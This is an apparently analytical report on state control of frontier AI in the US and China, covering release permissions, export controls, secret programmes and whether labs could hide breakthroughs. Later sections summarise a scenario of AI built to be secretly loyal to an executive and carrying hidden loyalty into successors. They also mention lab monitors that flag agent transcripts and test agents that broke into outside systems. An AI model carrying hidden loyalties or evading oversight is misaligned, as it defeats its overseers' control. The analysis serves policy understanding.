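| 26 June to 8 July | Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Permission, by request |
| July | Reported approval of early-access lists | Permission |
| August | Secret framework for closed models | Visibility on paper, permission in practice |

Officially, the administration does not approve releases. Trump's order disclaims any licensing requirement, and the White House describes cooperation as voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the measures together amount to licensing in practice, because the letter to Anthropic is an implicit threat to any company that refuses a request.

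Whether compliance is voluntary is best judged by what happens to a company that refuses. By Sacks's account, Anthropic refused in June and lost both models within hours of the letter. OpenAI agreed two weeks later and kept its partners. These are only two cases, and Anthropic had been on bad terms with the administration since February, so a friendlier company might have faced milder consequences for refusing. But a company's lawyers would have to plan for the worse outcome, and that gives officials real power over releases.

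Froman goes too far in considering it settled that the government, not companies, will decide whether a model or a particular use is too dangerous. Anthropic did not agree to what the Pentagon wanted for military use, and the Pentagon had to look for other suppliers. Officials have intervened in only a few model launches, over hacking risks, and the framework does not cover models with downloadable weights.

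None of these measures lets officials choose what a company trains, how much computing power it uses or who works on it. The export letter came closest, because it barred foreign employees from using the new models at work. A company with many foreign researchers would lose part of its team while such a ban lasted. Export law is the only tool officials have used to restrict a company's internal work, and they did so only briefly and apparently as a side effect of a ban on customers.

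The government does not yet control any leading model under the earlier definition, because it makes far fewer than half of the important decisions. It shares control over release and has almost no control over research.

### Are some firms favoured?

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), they argued that secrecy protects the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing what the framework contains. Officials had shown it to a selected group of companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers.

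A company that has read the rules can plan its launches around them, which is a real advantage. But it matters only to developers whose models are closed and good enough at hacking to qualify, and few small companies have such models. The exemption for downloadable models may be a bigger advantage, and it benefits Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, large companies that have campaigned together for open weights.

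A more serious charge is that the administration rewards friends and punishes critics. Rozenshtein reported in June that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated Anthropic's trouble. Less than two weeks later, however, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Anthropic's models were offline for 19 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days for approval. Anthropic still fared worse, because it had to withdraw a product from existing customers, but the government clearly did not exempt OpenAI.

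The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or holding back a company that competes with one of the president's investments. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would find it hard to tell because the framework is unpublished.

Anthropic has so far stayed at the frontier of AI development even though the Pentagon treats it as a security risk. After the February ban, it released Fable 5, attended the August meeting and sold shares to the public. By December, its Fable 5.2 led the index that Raschka used to compare models.

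### What holds the government back

The US government could not take control of Anthropic by buying shares on the stock market, even if it bought every one. According to Fortune's report on Anthropic's October filing, a trust elects most of the board, and a single share, held by the seven founders through a company, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. But this structure protects Anthropic only from shareholders, not from another letter from the Commerce Department.

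Cloud companies make it harder for the government to take over an AI developer outright, but they make lighter forms of control easier. The Cairo Review points out that the laboratories have contracts for computing, chips and energy, so a seizure would affect many other businesses too. But when a developer rents computers, the cloud company can report it to the government. Amazon reportedly warned officials about Fable even though it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its computing power.

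Some on the right also oppose government control on principle. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published four days before the export letter, Adam Thierer rejects equity stakes and profit-sharing as well as full nationalisation. He argues that officials would end up deciding which firms deserve support and which technical approaches to develop, weakening competition. He would address the risks through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. This position is awkward for an administration that came to office promising less regulation, but it didn't prevent the letter.

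Foreign customers may be a stronger restraint. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded to the ban by saying that it is never a good idea to have only one option, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Chinese models with downloadable weights are an obvious backup because no government can withdraw them. They are about three months behind US models, but each sudden ban makes that lag easier for foreign banks and ministries to accept.

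This restraint has limits. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that no other country is close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the administration reconsider. The restraint would also matter less if officials came to see AI mainly as a weapon, since governments rarely mind losing export sales of their best weapons.

### Calls for more control, and a new Congress

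Like Sanders and Trump, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn wants a bigger role for the state. Her draft bill mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which The Cairo Review takes as a sign of contingency planning rather than immediate policy. No proposal of this kind had become law by December 2026.

Support for a proper licensing power is broader. Shortly before the export letter arrived, Amodei called for the government to be able to block models that outside assessors find too dangerous, with protections against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress also accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Other companies favour weaker measures. OpenAI prefers a single national standard to differing state laws, and Google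 has proposed voluntary audits by an independent body under federal supervision.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators had asked the White House how it evaluates models and why it had restricted Anthropic, so hearings seem likely. A new law is less certain, because Trump would have to sign it or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto.

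It is also unclear whether Congress would increase state control. A licensing law with published standards would make it harder for a president to ban a model by letter. But it could also give the state firmer control over releases, because it would last longer than one administration and companies could not hope to win in court by arguing that officials had stretched an export rule.

### Four triggers for deeper control

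The Cairo Review lists four events that could lead the US government to go beyond granting permission and adopt what it calls operational integration, which would include classified development, government priority access to chips, and secure sites for some models.

Mythos was an early example of a model with a widely recognised dangerous ability. It led to the June order and probably to the export letter. The government responded with tests and access restrictions but didn't take over development. A model that could do AI research on its own might provoke a stronger response, but the current secret benchmark measures hacking rather than that ability.

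There is no public sign that officials have discovered a large training run or jump in ability too late. Early access to models makes this less likely, as long as companies keep cooperating. In the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, which shows that companies can be surprised by what their own models do.

**Military dependence** is a trigger that has partly occurred. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the appeals court, the armed forces used Anthropic's technology in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president. The Pentagon then allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude, so it evidently could not do so immediately. But it had other suppliers, and a government with several good suppliers doesn't need to command any of them. If one developer moved well ahead of the rest, the military's dependence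 on it would be a greater threat to that company's independence.

A geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese model overtaking the American ones, would test the administration's belief that American companies win by being left alone. American models still lead, and Washington has not treated any Chinese release as an emergency on the scale of Mythos.

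## How far does the Chinese government direct AI development?

A Chinese company needs official approval before it offers an AI model to the public. American officials gained a similar power only in 2026, and without a law. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the think tank CNAS, describes the Chinese procedure. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, keeps a central register of public-facing AI products. To register a product, a developer has to submit documents and pass a broad security assessment. The rules also require models to "reflect socialist core values", and they give officials access to the training data and the model's weights.

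These rules affect training as well as release, because a company has to teach its model to refuse politically forbidden requests. They don't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

### Deals, chips, money and passports

Chinese officials can use security reviews to stop the sale of an AI company, even one that has moved its headquarters abroad. Manus, a start-up that developed a popular AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2–2.5 billion. Rong (2026) reports in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, that several ministries opened an investigation within two weeks. The office that reviews foreign investments banned the purchase in April 2026, Rong writes, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again.

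Data security reviews work in a similar way. In July 2021, the internet regulator began reviewing the ride-hailing company Didi two days after it sold shares in New York. Didi later left the New York exchange.

Local governments help AI companies pay for computing power. Shanghai pays 10% of a company's cost of renting computers in the city to train a large model, according to *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American policy group SCSP. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek develops its models, set aside 50 million yuan a year (about $7 million) for smaller companies. That is too little to give the city much influence over DeepSeek, which raised a thousand times as much in June 2026.

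National officials have more influence through the choice of chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that they had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. DeepSeek tried, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to American Nvidia chips for training. In November 2025, Reuters reported that officials had also told new data centres built with state money to use only Chinese AI chips.

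The state also invests in AI companies. Before DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in June 2026, there was speculation that a state chip fund would lead it. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, instead put in about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan himself. At the reported valuation of 400 billion yuan, the other investors together got only about 7.5% of the company.

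State investors took a larger part in the next round, in October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes some of them as among the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) found the state-owned telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom in the company register. They invested through a partnership, and the manager of such a partnership usually holds the votes. So the state now has money in DeepSeek, but there is no sign that it has taken control from Liang.

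Chinese officials sometimes put pressure on AI companies without publishing a rule. In February 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. In summer 2026, officials held closed-door talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also called Z.AI) about limiting foreign access to their best models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* notes that the commerce ministry led the talks and that the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China.

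### Steering or owning?

The Cairo Review argues that the Chinese government steers AI companies because it has little to gain from seizing them. The government can already influence them through licences, computing power, contracts and quiet instructions. A seizure could drive away the best researchers and slow the work, and extra computing power from the state might not make up for that loss.

This argument fits DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba well. They compete with one another for engineers and customers, and they release new models every few months. It also fits the Manus case, because officials blocked the sale and then left the company independent.

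The Cairo Review expects the government to take tougher measures if a company becomes indispensable and resists guidance, if war over Taiwan seems close, or if American laboratories cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms with other priorities. Even then, it expects officials to start with tighter licensing, control over computing power and direct orders, and to formally nationalise a company only if these fail.

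Remler sees much less separation between company and state. A 2017 law requires every Chinese organisation and citizen to help the intelligence services, and he thinks no Chinese company has "the legal basis or political space to refuse" a request from the Communist Party. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of firms it believes support the Chinese military, according to CISTEC's *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the list discriminatory.

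Remler is probably right about refusals. Anthropic publicly rejected the Pentagon's terms, sued the government and won in one of two courts. A Chinese developer would be unlikely to do the same. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days after its founder Jack Ma had criticised them. Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023, and the state did not have to buy the company.

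The Ant case strongly supports Remler's view. Officials will get their way on almost any single matter they care about. But pressing DeepSeek to try Huawei's chips could not make the chips work. A laboratory also makes countless decisions about data, experiments and model design, and officials can't make those well without the company's expertise.

Remler concedes that practical difficulties slow the military's adoption of commercial AI. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese laboratories are deeply involved in the military-industrial complex, whereas Anthropic has engineers inside the NSA. So "nationalised in all but name" is a better description of what the government could demand than of what it does from day to day.

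### The October export controls

On 16 October 2026, the Chinese government published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that companies could not export 14 of the technologies at all and would need a licence for the other 26. The proposed ban includes AI that writes and mutates malicious software, models trained on the most sensitive national data, and powerful agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

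Rong lists the technical thresholds for the restricted group:

| Technology | Main conditions for needing a licence |
|---|---|
| Large models | At least 10²⁶ operations in training, or at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's ten most capable models |
| Agents | Breaking a task into 20 or more steps, running 60 or more agents together, or using 200 or more outside tools, each with set success rates |
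| Chip design | Advanced features, such as manufacturing at 14 nanometres or below |
| Computing clusters | More than 10,000 AI chips |

The draft would cover a model that meets any one of the conditions. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 would qualify because they all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but would qualify by ranking in the top ten. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so among these four it would mainly affect ERNIE 5.0, whose weights Baidu has kept private.

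Under these rules, officials would decide whether a company may sell or license a restricted model's technology to foreigners, come under foreign control, or install an unpublished model on servers abroad. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that exporters had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement, although public consultation ran until 15 November. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

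The American letter to Anthropic in June did almost the reverse, cutting off foreign users even though the weights stayed on the company's servers. The Chinese draft would restrict ordinary business much less, and would still let companies train any models they like and use them in China.

However, the ranking condition could matter a great deal later, because fixed thresholds go out of date but a world-leading model would always be in the top ten. A Chinese company that built the first advanced AI system would therefore need permission to take it abroad, whatever its size. Publishing the weights would be easier, because the draft offers automatic licences for open-source releases. But officials can withdraw an automatic licence, and in the summer they had already discussed restricting unreleased models.

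### Is there a secret state programme?

A Chinese government project to build AGI could exist without anyone outside knowing. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, suggests that such a project might be in Beijing Military City. The Chinese military is building this heavily guarded complex on about 1,500 acres in the south-west of the capital, and there are signs of construction underground. Webster points out that the site has room for a very large data centre, and that a nearby lake could cool the computers and partly hide their heat.

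Webster also admits that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the site. He says the Communist Party would hide any such evidence, which is true but makes the theory very hard to disprove. He accepts that the complex is probably a bunker for wartime commanders, which would also need guards, space and deep excavation. His comparison with Meta's data centre in Louisiana is misleading too, because the 92 acres he gives for the campus is roughly its planned floor area. The land covers about 2,250 acres.

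Strider and SCSP offer firmer evidence of military links. Of 856 organisations involved in China's AI data centres, they found 88 (about 10%) with ties to the armed forces, the defence industry or bodies under American sanctions. The category is broad, though, because it includes suppliers as well as owners, and a company can have ties to a sanctioned body without doing military work. Anyone using the same method in America would also find many military ties, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon.

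Purchasing records show that the Chinese military wants to use AI. In October 2025, Reuters reported finding a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models and one that mentioned Alibaba's. Anyone can download these models, so the tenders do not show that either company helped. They also suggest that the military adapts commercial models, which would be odd if it had a better one of its own, although a very secret project might not share its model with ordinary units.

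The state openly supports research on general AI. The state-linked Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence says it wants to create general intelligent agents. But the seven leading Chinese developers in Remler's report are all companies: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu.

### Not enough chips to hide

A secret programme would need chips that China's companies also want. Strider and SCSP counted 184 AI data centres in China, some of them only announced, with a combined computing capacity of 750 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second). If that figure refers to the 16-bit calculations common in AI, it equals about 750,000 H100s, less than half of what OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025. The average site would then have the equivalent of about 4,000 H100s, whereas the largest known training run would need more than 50,000 even if it lasted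 nine months.

China has built more since that count in early 2025, and some sites are far larger than average. But shortages continued into 2026, partly because of government policy. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US commission, Lohn (2026) explained that the Chinese government was promoting domestic chips despite the immediate drawbacks. Shortly before that testimony, the US commerce secretary told senators that China had not yet bought any of the American chips that Washington had agreed to sell.

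Smuggling could partly fill the gap. Lohn estimates that billions of dollars' worth of chips are smuggled. At roughly $30,000 each, 50,000 H100s would cost $1.5 billion, so a determined state could probably gather enough for one very large training run. It would need more for the experiments that come first, and would have to take many of the chips from companies that are already short of them. Those companies would then release weaker models or release later, which foreign analysts would notice even if they never found the data centre.

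It is therefore quite plausible that the Chinese government has a modest secret AI project, but the project is unlikely to be ahead of both the Chinese and the American companies. Chip shortages would be less of an obstacle if the government instead waited for DeepSeek or Moonshot to succeed and then took over the company.

### If a Chinese company came first

In April 2026, Lohn thought that Chinese models were usually about half a year behind the leading American ones. Raschka estimated that the best Chinese open model in December was 93 days behind. The estimates use different methods, so they don't show that the gap has halved, but three months is a short lead in a field where nobody knows which improvement will matter most.

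Catching up is also easier than overtaking. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. Distillation can help a developer get close to the leader, but it can't do much for a company already in front. The measured gap covers only released models. Lohn adds that China is mostly competing to spread cheap, useful models, not to build the most capable system at any cost. DeepSeek is an exception. Its founder told investors in May that the company wanted only to make its models more intelligent.

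On the four-step scale, the Chinese government has compulsory visibility and strong power to permit or block public releases. It also has some power of direction, since it influences chips, foreign deals and the political content of training, but it doesn't routinely set research goals or decide how a company uses a model internally. This puts it about one step ahead of the US government, though it does not clearly control any leading model. It could move up the scale much faster than the US government could, because it would not need a new law or fear a long court case.

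A Chinese company that built the first advanced AI system would thus be more likely than an American one to lose control of it to the state. But officials might not notice the system in time. Their register covers only public products, so a company could use the system in its own research for weeks before it had to submit anything. If it then published the weights, it would be too late for the state to take control.

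The forecasting workshop's 34% doesn't cover this case. Suppose, as a guess, that the chance of government control is 75% if a Chinese company comes first and 35% if an American one does. Moving ten percentage points of probability from American to Chinese companies would then raise the overall chance of government control by four points. The adjustment is modest because American companies are still ahead, but it would grow quickly if Chinese companies caught up.

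## Could a private project reach advanced AI in secret?

A government can only take over a project it knows about. Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk lists three ways private developers might avoid a takeover. AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to anticipate, the developers might work in secret until they succeed, or they might move to a country where no one can take them over. He first wrote this in 2013, when a secret AI project could mean a few programmers with a clever idea. A leading model now takes tens of thousands of chips to train, which changes how plausible each of these is.

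How hard it is to keep a project secret also depends on what the developers are hiding. An unknown organisation has to conceal its chips, staff, money and buildings, whereas a well-known company can acquire these openly and only has to conceal what its newest model can do. Companies already do this to protect themselves from competitors.

### A sudden jump

In the comments on KatjaGrace's post, Christiano described how a surprise could put one company far ahead. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company might go from holding 0.01% of the world's resources to holding 90%, because everyone had undervalued its skills and equipment. He thought this fairly unlikely, since the change would have to be fast and unexpected, and he expected clearer communication to make it even less likely.

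It is now hard to imagine advanced AI taking governments completely by surprise. Investors value Anthropic at well over a trillion dollars, and forecasters publish dates for when AI will be able to do AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to develop its own successor could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Officials might still be wrong about the month it arrives and the company that builds it.

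The jump could also come from outside the industry, if someone discovered a method that needed a thousandth of the usual computing power. But KatjaGrace pointed out that until an AI contributes most of its own improvement, most of it comes from the rest of the world, so rivals are probably improving at a similar rate. The leading companies also have the most chips for testing new ideas and the best models to help. A sudden jump is therefore most likely inside a company that officials already know about.

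### What a hidden organisation would need

Suppose a group wanted to train a leading model without any government finding out, using 100,000 H100 chips for 90 days. At 40% of its theoretical speed, each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the chips would do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in total. At $30,000 each, they would cost $3 billion.

That is about 60% of the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest known run. The same chips could match that run in 145 days. The biggest runs of 2026 are probably larger than any developer has disclosed. The long-term trend suggests they use about 10²⁷ operations, which would take these chips more than nine months, and nine months is about the longest that it makes sense for a run to last.

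The project would also need computing power for experiments and trial models. If these took twice as much as the final run, the chips would be busy for nine months in total. OpenAI had the equivalent of 17 times as many chips at the end of 2025. With today's methods, a hidden group of this size could train a very good model but would be unlikely to overtake the leaders.

| Need | Rough amount |
|---|---|
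| Chips | 100,000 H100s, about $3 billion |
| Buildings, networking and power equipment | Perhaps another $2 billion |
| Chip time | 90 days for the final run, about 180 for earlier work |
| Researchers and engineers | About 200, or $200 million a year at $1 million each |

Renting the chips would be much cheaper. At $2 to $3 an hour per chip, the final run would cost $430–650 million. But the cloud company would know that an unknown customer was using 100,000 chips at once, and it might tell the government, as Amazon reportedly did about Fable.

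A few private investors could pay for all this without a public fundraising round. Liang Wenfeng put about $2.8 billion of his own money into DeepSeek in June 2026, almost enough for the chips. DeepSeek's history also suggests that an ordinary business could provide cover for owning the chips. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had about 10,000 Nvidia chips by 2022 and a business reason to own them. Although DeepSeek published its research, most foreigners underestimated it until January 2025.

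Buying the chips quietly would be harder than paying for them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce limits on AI, reports that public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A hidden project would need 100,000 chips, or about a tenth of those. This makes the project possible in theory, but the missing chips presumably belong to many small owners, and governments have customs and sales records that researchers lack. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal, although they can't rule it out.

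### Two hundred people keeping quiet

About 200 people contributed to V3, the model that DeepSeek released in December 2024. Suppose a hidden project had that many staff, and each had a 1% chance per year of telling someone who alerted the authorities. If these chances were independent, the project would have a 13% chance of staying secret for one year and a 2% chance for two. If the risk per person were 0.1%, the chance of staying secret for two years would rise to 67%. A project with 20 staff and the original 1% risk would have the same chance.

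A secret project needs a small, loyal team, but a small team would struggle to run 100,000 chips. The managers could hire more people and hide the project's purpose from most of them, as the Manhattan Project did. Technicians can replace broken servers without knowing what the servers compute, but the researchers would have to know.

A private group would also lack the tools that governments use to keep secrets. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how families came to Los Alamos by train under code names and lived in a fenced town that appeared on no map. The US government could use the law and the army to enforce this secrecy, and spies still got in. A project hiding from its own government could not have anyone prosecuted for talking. Its best way to keep employees quiet would be to pay them well, but an unhappy employee with enough money can afford to leave.

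### Cheaper methods and free weights

Such a project will need fewer chips as methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. If that continues, a project that needs 100,000 chips, costing $3 billion, will need only about 12,500 two years later, costing under $400 million.

The project could also spread its chips over several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that developers may be able to train a dangerous model on many separate clusters of about 5,000 chips. Each cluster would need roughly 6 megawatts, which many existing data centres have. But 100,000 chips would fill 20 such sites, and every additional site involves more landlords, technicians and network contracts.

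Cheaper training helps the leaders too. By the time a hidden group can afford to train a model like today's best, the leading companies will have built better ones. The hidden group would have a much better chance of being first if governments stopped or slowed the companies they knew about. A pause on large training runs would keep the leaders from advancing while the cost of catching up kept falling. A government that wants to restrict known projects therefore has more reason to look for hidden ones.

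A hidden group could also save computing power by starting from a free model. Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about three months behind the best released closed models in December 2026. The group could then skip the first and often largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge quantity of text. It could concentrate on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. If that stage took a tenth of the computing power in the original estimate, 10,000 chips costing $300 million could finish this training in about 90 days.

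But every company and government can download the same weights, so a hidden group would need a better idea than everyone else's. It would also start more than three months behind, because that comparison leaves out models that the leading companies have built but not released. If those companies are progressing at twice the old pace, a three-month delay now puts a group as far behind as a six-month delay used to.

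A downloaded model may eventually be good enough to replace most of the 200 researchers. That would solve the problem of keeping them quiet, though the group would need more chips to run the model. But if the present gap persists, the leading companies would have had an equally capable model three months earlier. Stealing weights has the same drawback, because the thief gets a system that somebody else built first.

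### Known companies, unknown models

In 2026 Anthropic gave the public several glimpses of a model that nobody outside the company could use. Computer scientists had long assumed that no method could be substantially faster than the known ones at checking whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, a problem called 3SUM. On 5 October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) showed that this assumption was false, along with a similar one about finding shortest routes through a network. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which Williams and Josh Alman simplified and strengthened.

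Three weeks later, another internal Claude model disproved an even better-known assumption, about how long it must take to solve a kind of logic puzzle. A computer can check the proof in Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

The internal model was probably only months ahead of the public ones. Williams gave two released Claude models unpublished notes on an approach that she and a student had tried years before, and both completed the main step within half an hour. Without the notes, both failed in three attempts. The internal model had found the same approach by itself, which suggests that its lead was real. Outsiders know about the lead only because Anthropic chose to publish the proofs, which a company trying to hide its progress would have kept to itself.

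Unreleased models also affect how fast AI appears to be improving. METR estimates that Anthropic has doubled its pace of progress since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could see steady progress with a single leap at Mythos. The continuing acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included.

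Anthropic has also begun to measure how much of its research AI does. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains the method. The company sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into 542 categories. One Claude model studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and another rated how much of the work AI did. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work entirely on its own, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

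The company produced these figures itself, using its own model's judgement, so the exact percentage deserves little trust. But a rise from under 1% to about a quarter in six months is too large to dismiss as a quirk of the ratings. Nobody outside the company could have measured it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the world can't currently see what goes on inside AI companies.

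Commercial secrecy is enough to explain why AI companies publish little about their progress. Anthropic let evaluators see a great deal of private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed most of the evidence they had found most informative from the published version, saying it could help other developers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded to a graph from OpenAI with a similar one showing how well Anthropic's models predict text after the first stage of training. He notes that companies rarely share such data. The measure doesn't cover reinforcement learning, so a company could make large gains there without any change in the graph.

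A company could therefore conceal a breakthrough almost without changing its behaviour, whereas a hidden organisation would have to deceive its suppliers, bank, neighbours and the tax office for years.

### What companies have to disclose

No federal law requires an American company to tell the government about a new model before releasing it. Early access under the June 2026 order is voluntary, and because the order's benchmark tests hacking, a model that was excellent at AI research but ordinary at hacking might not qualify. A company that released a model without telling officials first would risk another export letter, but that threat doesn't cover a model the company keeps for itself.

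State and European laws go slightly further. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency office summaries, usually every three months, of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The European Union requires developers to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations in training, but it is less clear that this covers a model that never leaves the company.

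None of these rules ensures that the federal government promptly learns what a model can do inside the company. An emergency office in Sacramento receives a summary every three months, so even an honest summary may arrive too late.

### How a company could outrun officials

Suppose a company's new model is a much better AI researcher than anything before it. The staff let it run more of the experiments, and it finds ways to train a better model, which then speeds up the work again. The company can repeat this cycle without releasing anything, hiring anyone or opening a new data centre, so outsiders would see an ordinary company with a product a few months old.

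The events of 2026 suggest how long officials might remain unaware of a private project's progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it assessed.

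If AI progress were twice as fast as before, a 113-day delay would leave the reader behind by about seven months of progress at the old pace. If it were ten times as fast, the gap would be about three years. Officials could probably get the news sooner than the public by asking for it, but only if they knew what to ask.

Governments could act quickly once they understood the danger. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of receiving the Commerce Department's letter. Learning that something has happened and agreeing on what it means takes longer. Even people who follow AI closely have trouble with this. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected to find much acceleration at Anthropic.

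A company's leaders might also hide a breakthrough deliberately. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a few executives could keep the best system to themselves, citing security or productivity. As AI replaced employees, fewer people would be able to warn anyone. A chief executive could even have the AI build successors that were secretly loyal to him, and those could pass the loyalty on to later versions. A government that then took over the company would have the computers and the weights but no useful control of the system, which would still serve the former chief executive.

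This scenario requires AI far more capable than today's, and there is no sign that any company is attempting it. But it shows why a late government takeover might fail even if police entered the building unopposed.

### What could slow a company down or expose it

Computing power is the main physical limit. AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still has to wait for chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that staff would have to work about five times faster to double the overall rate of progress. A forecasting model from the AI Futures Project implies about eight times faster. Anthropic's estimate was higher still, at roughly ten times the gain it had observed.

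On any of these figures, tenfold progress would require research work to speed up enormously, so an explosion is more likely to last many months than a few weeks. This is only somewhat reassuring for officials. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis. A company could also turn customers away and use the freed computing power for research. OpenAI used about half of its computing power to serve users in 2025, so doing this would roughly double its research capacity.

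Customers would notice that, and they would also notice if a company stopped releasing better models while its competitors continued. A developer that depends on sales can't spend a year on research without releasing anything, but it could delay a release for two or three months and blame safety testing, and nobody would think it strange.

Investors push companies to be open because good news raises the share price. Anthropic is now a listed company, so it must publish regular accounts and must not mislead its shareholders. But American securities law does not generally require companies to announce a technical breakthrough immediately. A company could lawfully wait if it said nothing false and its executives did not trade on the secret.

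Leaks are a stronger safeguard. If 3,000 employees knew about a breakthrough and each had a 0.1% chance per year of reporting it, the secret would have only a 5% chance of lasting a year. But it would have a 61% chance of lasting two months, and far fewer than 3,000 people might know. Foreign spies could also find out. Perrigo reported in 2025 that outsiders could steal or monitor closely guarded models even in the most advanced data centres. If Chinese spies discovered a breakthrough at an American company, the American government might learn of it through its own spies in China.

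The US government already has some contact with AI developers. Anthropic has engineers at the NSA, and the Pentagon runs several companies' models on its classified networks. These arrangements mostly concern finished products, so an official who uses a model every day would notice that a new version was better but would learn little about the version still in training.

Access like METR's would reveal much more. Mowshowitz quotes a list that includes measurements from different stages of training, test scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company on similar terms. Congress could also subpoena the unredacted evidence, as Mowshowitz recommends.

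Even that would not guarantee an early warning, because an inspector working in the building could still miss the important experiment. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were both very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. The volume of activity is also a problem. Anthropic's AI agents made over a billion decisions in August, according to IT之家. Automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review only the 50 or so most urgent.

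A leading company would struggle to hide a breakthrough for a year, but could easily hide one for several weeks, perhaps without meaning to. Whether that is long enough to escape government control depends mostly on how much limits on computing power slow the acceleration of AI progress.

### Moving to a safe haven

Tomasik doubted that moving a private project to a safe haven would work, because other countries might suppress it as they suppress terrorism abroad. The developers would face practical obstacles even before other countries intervened.

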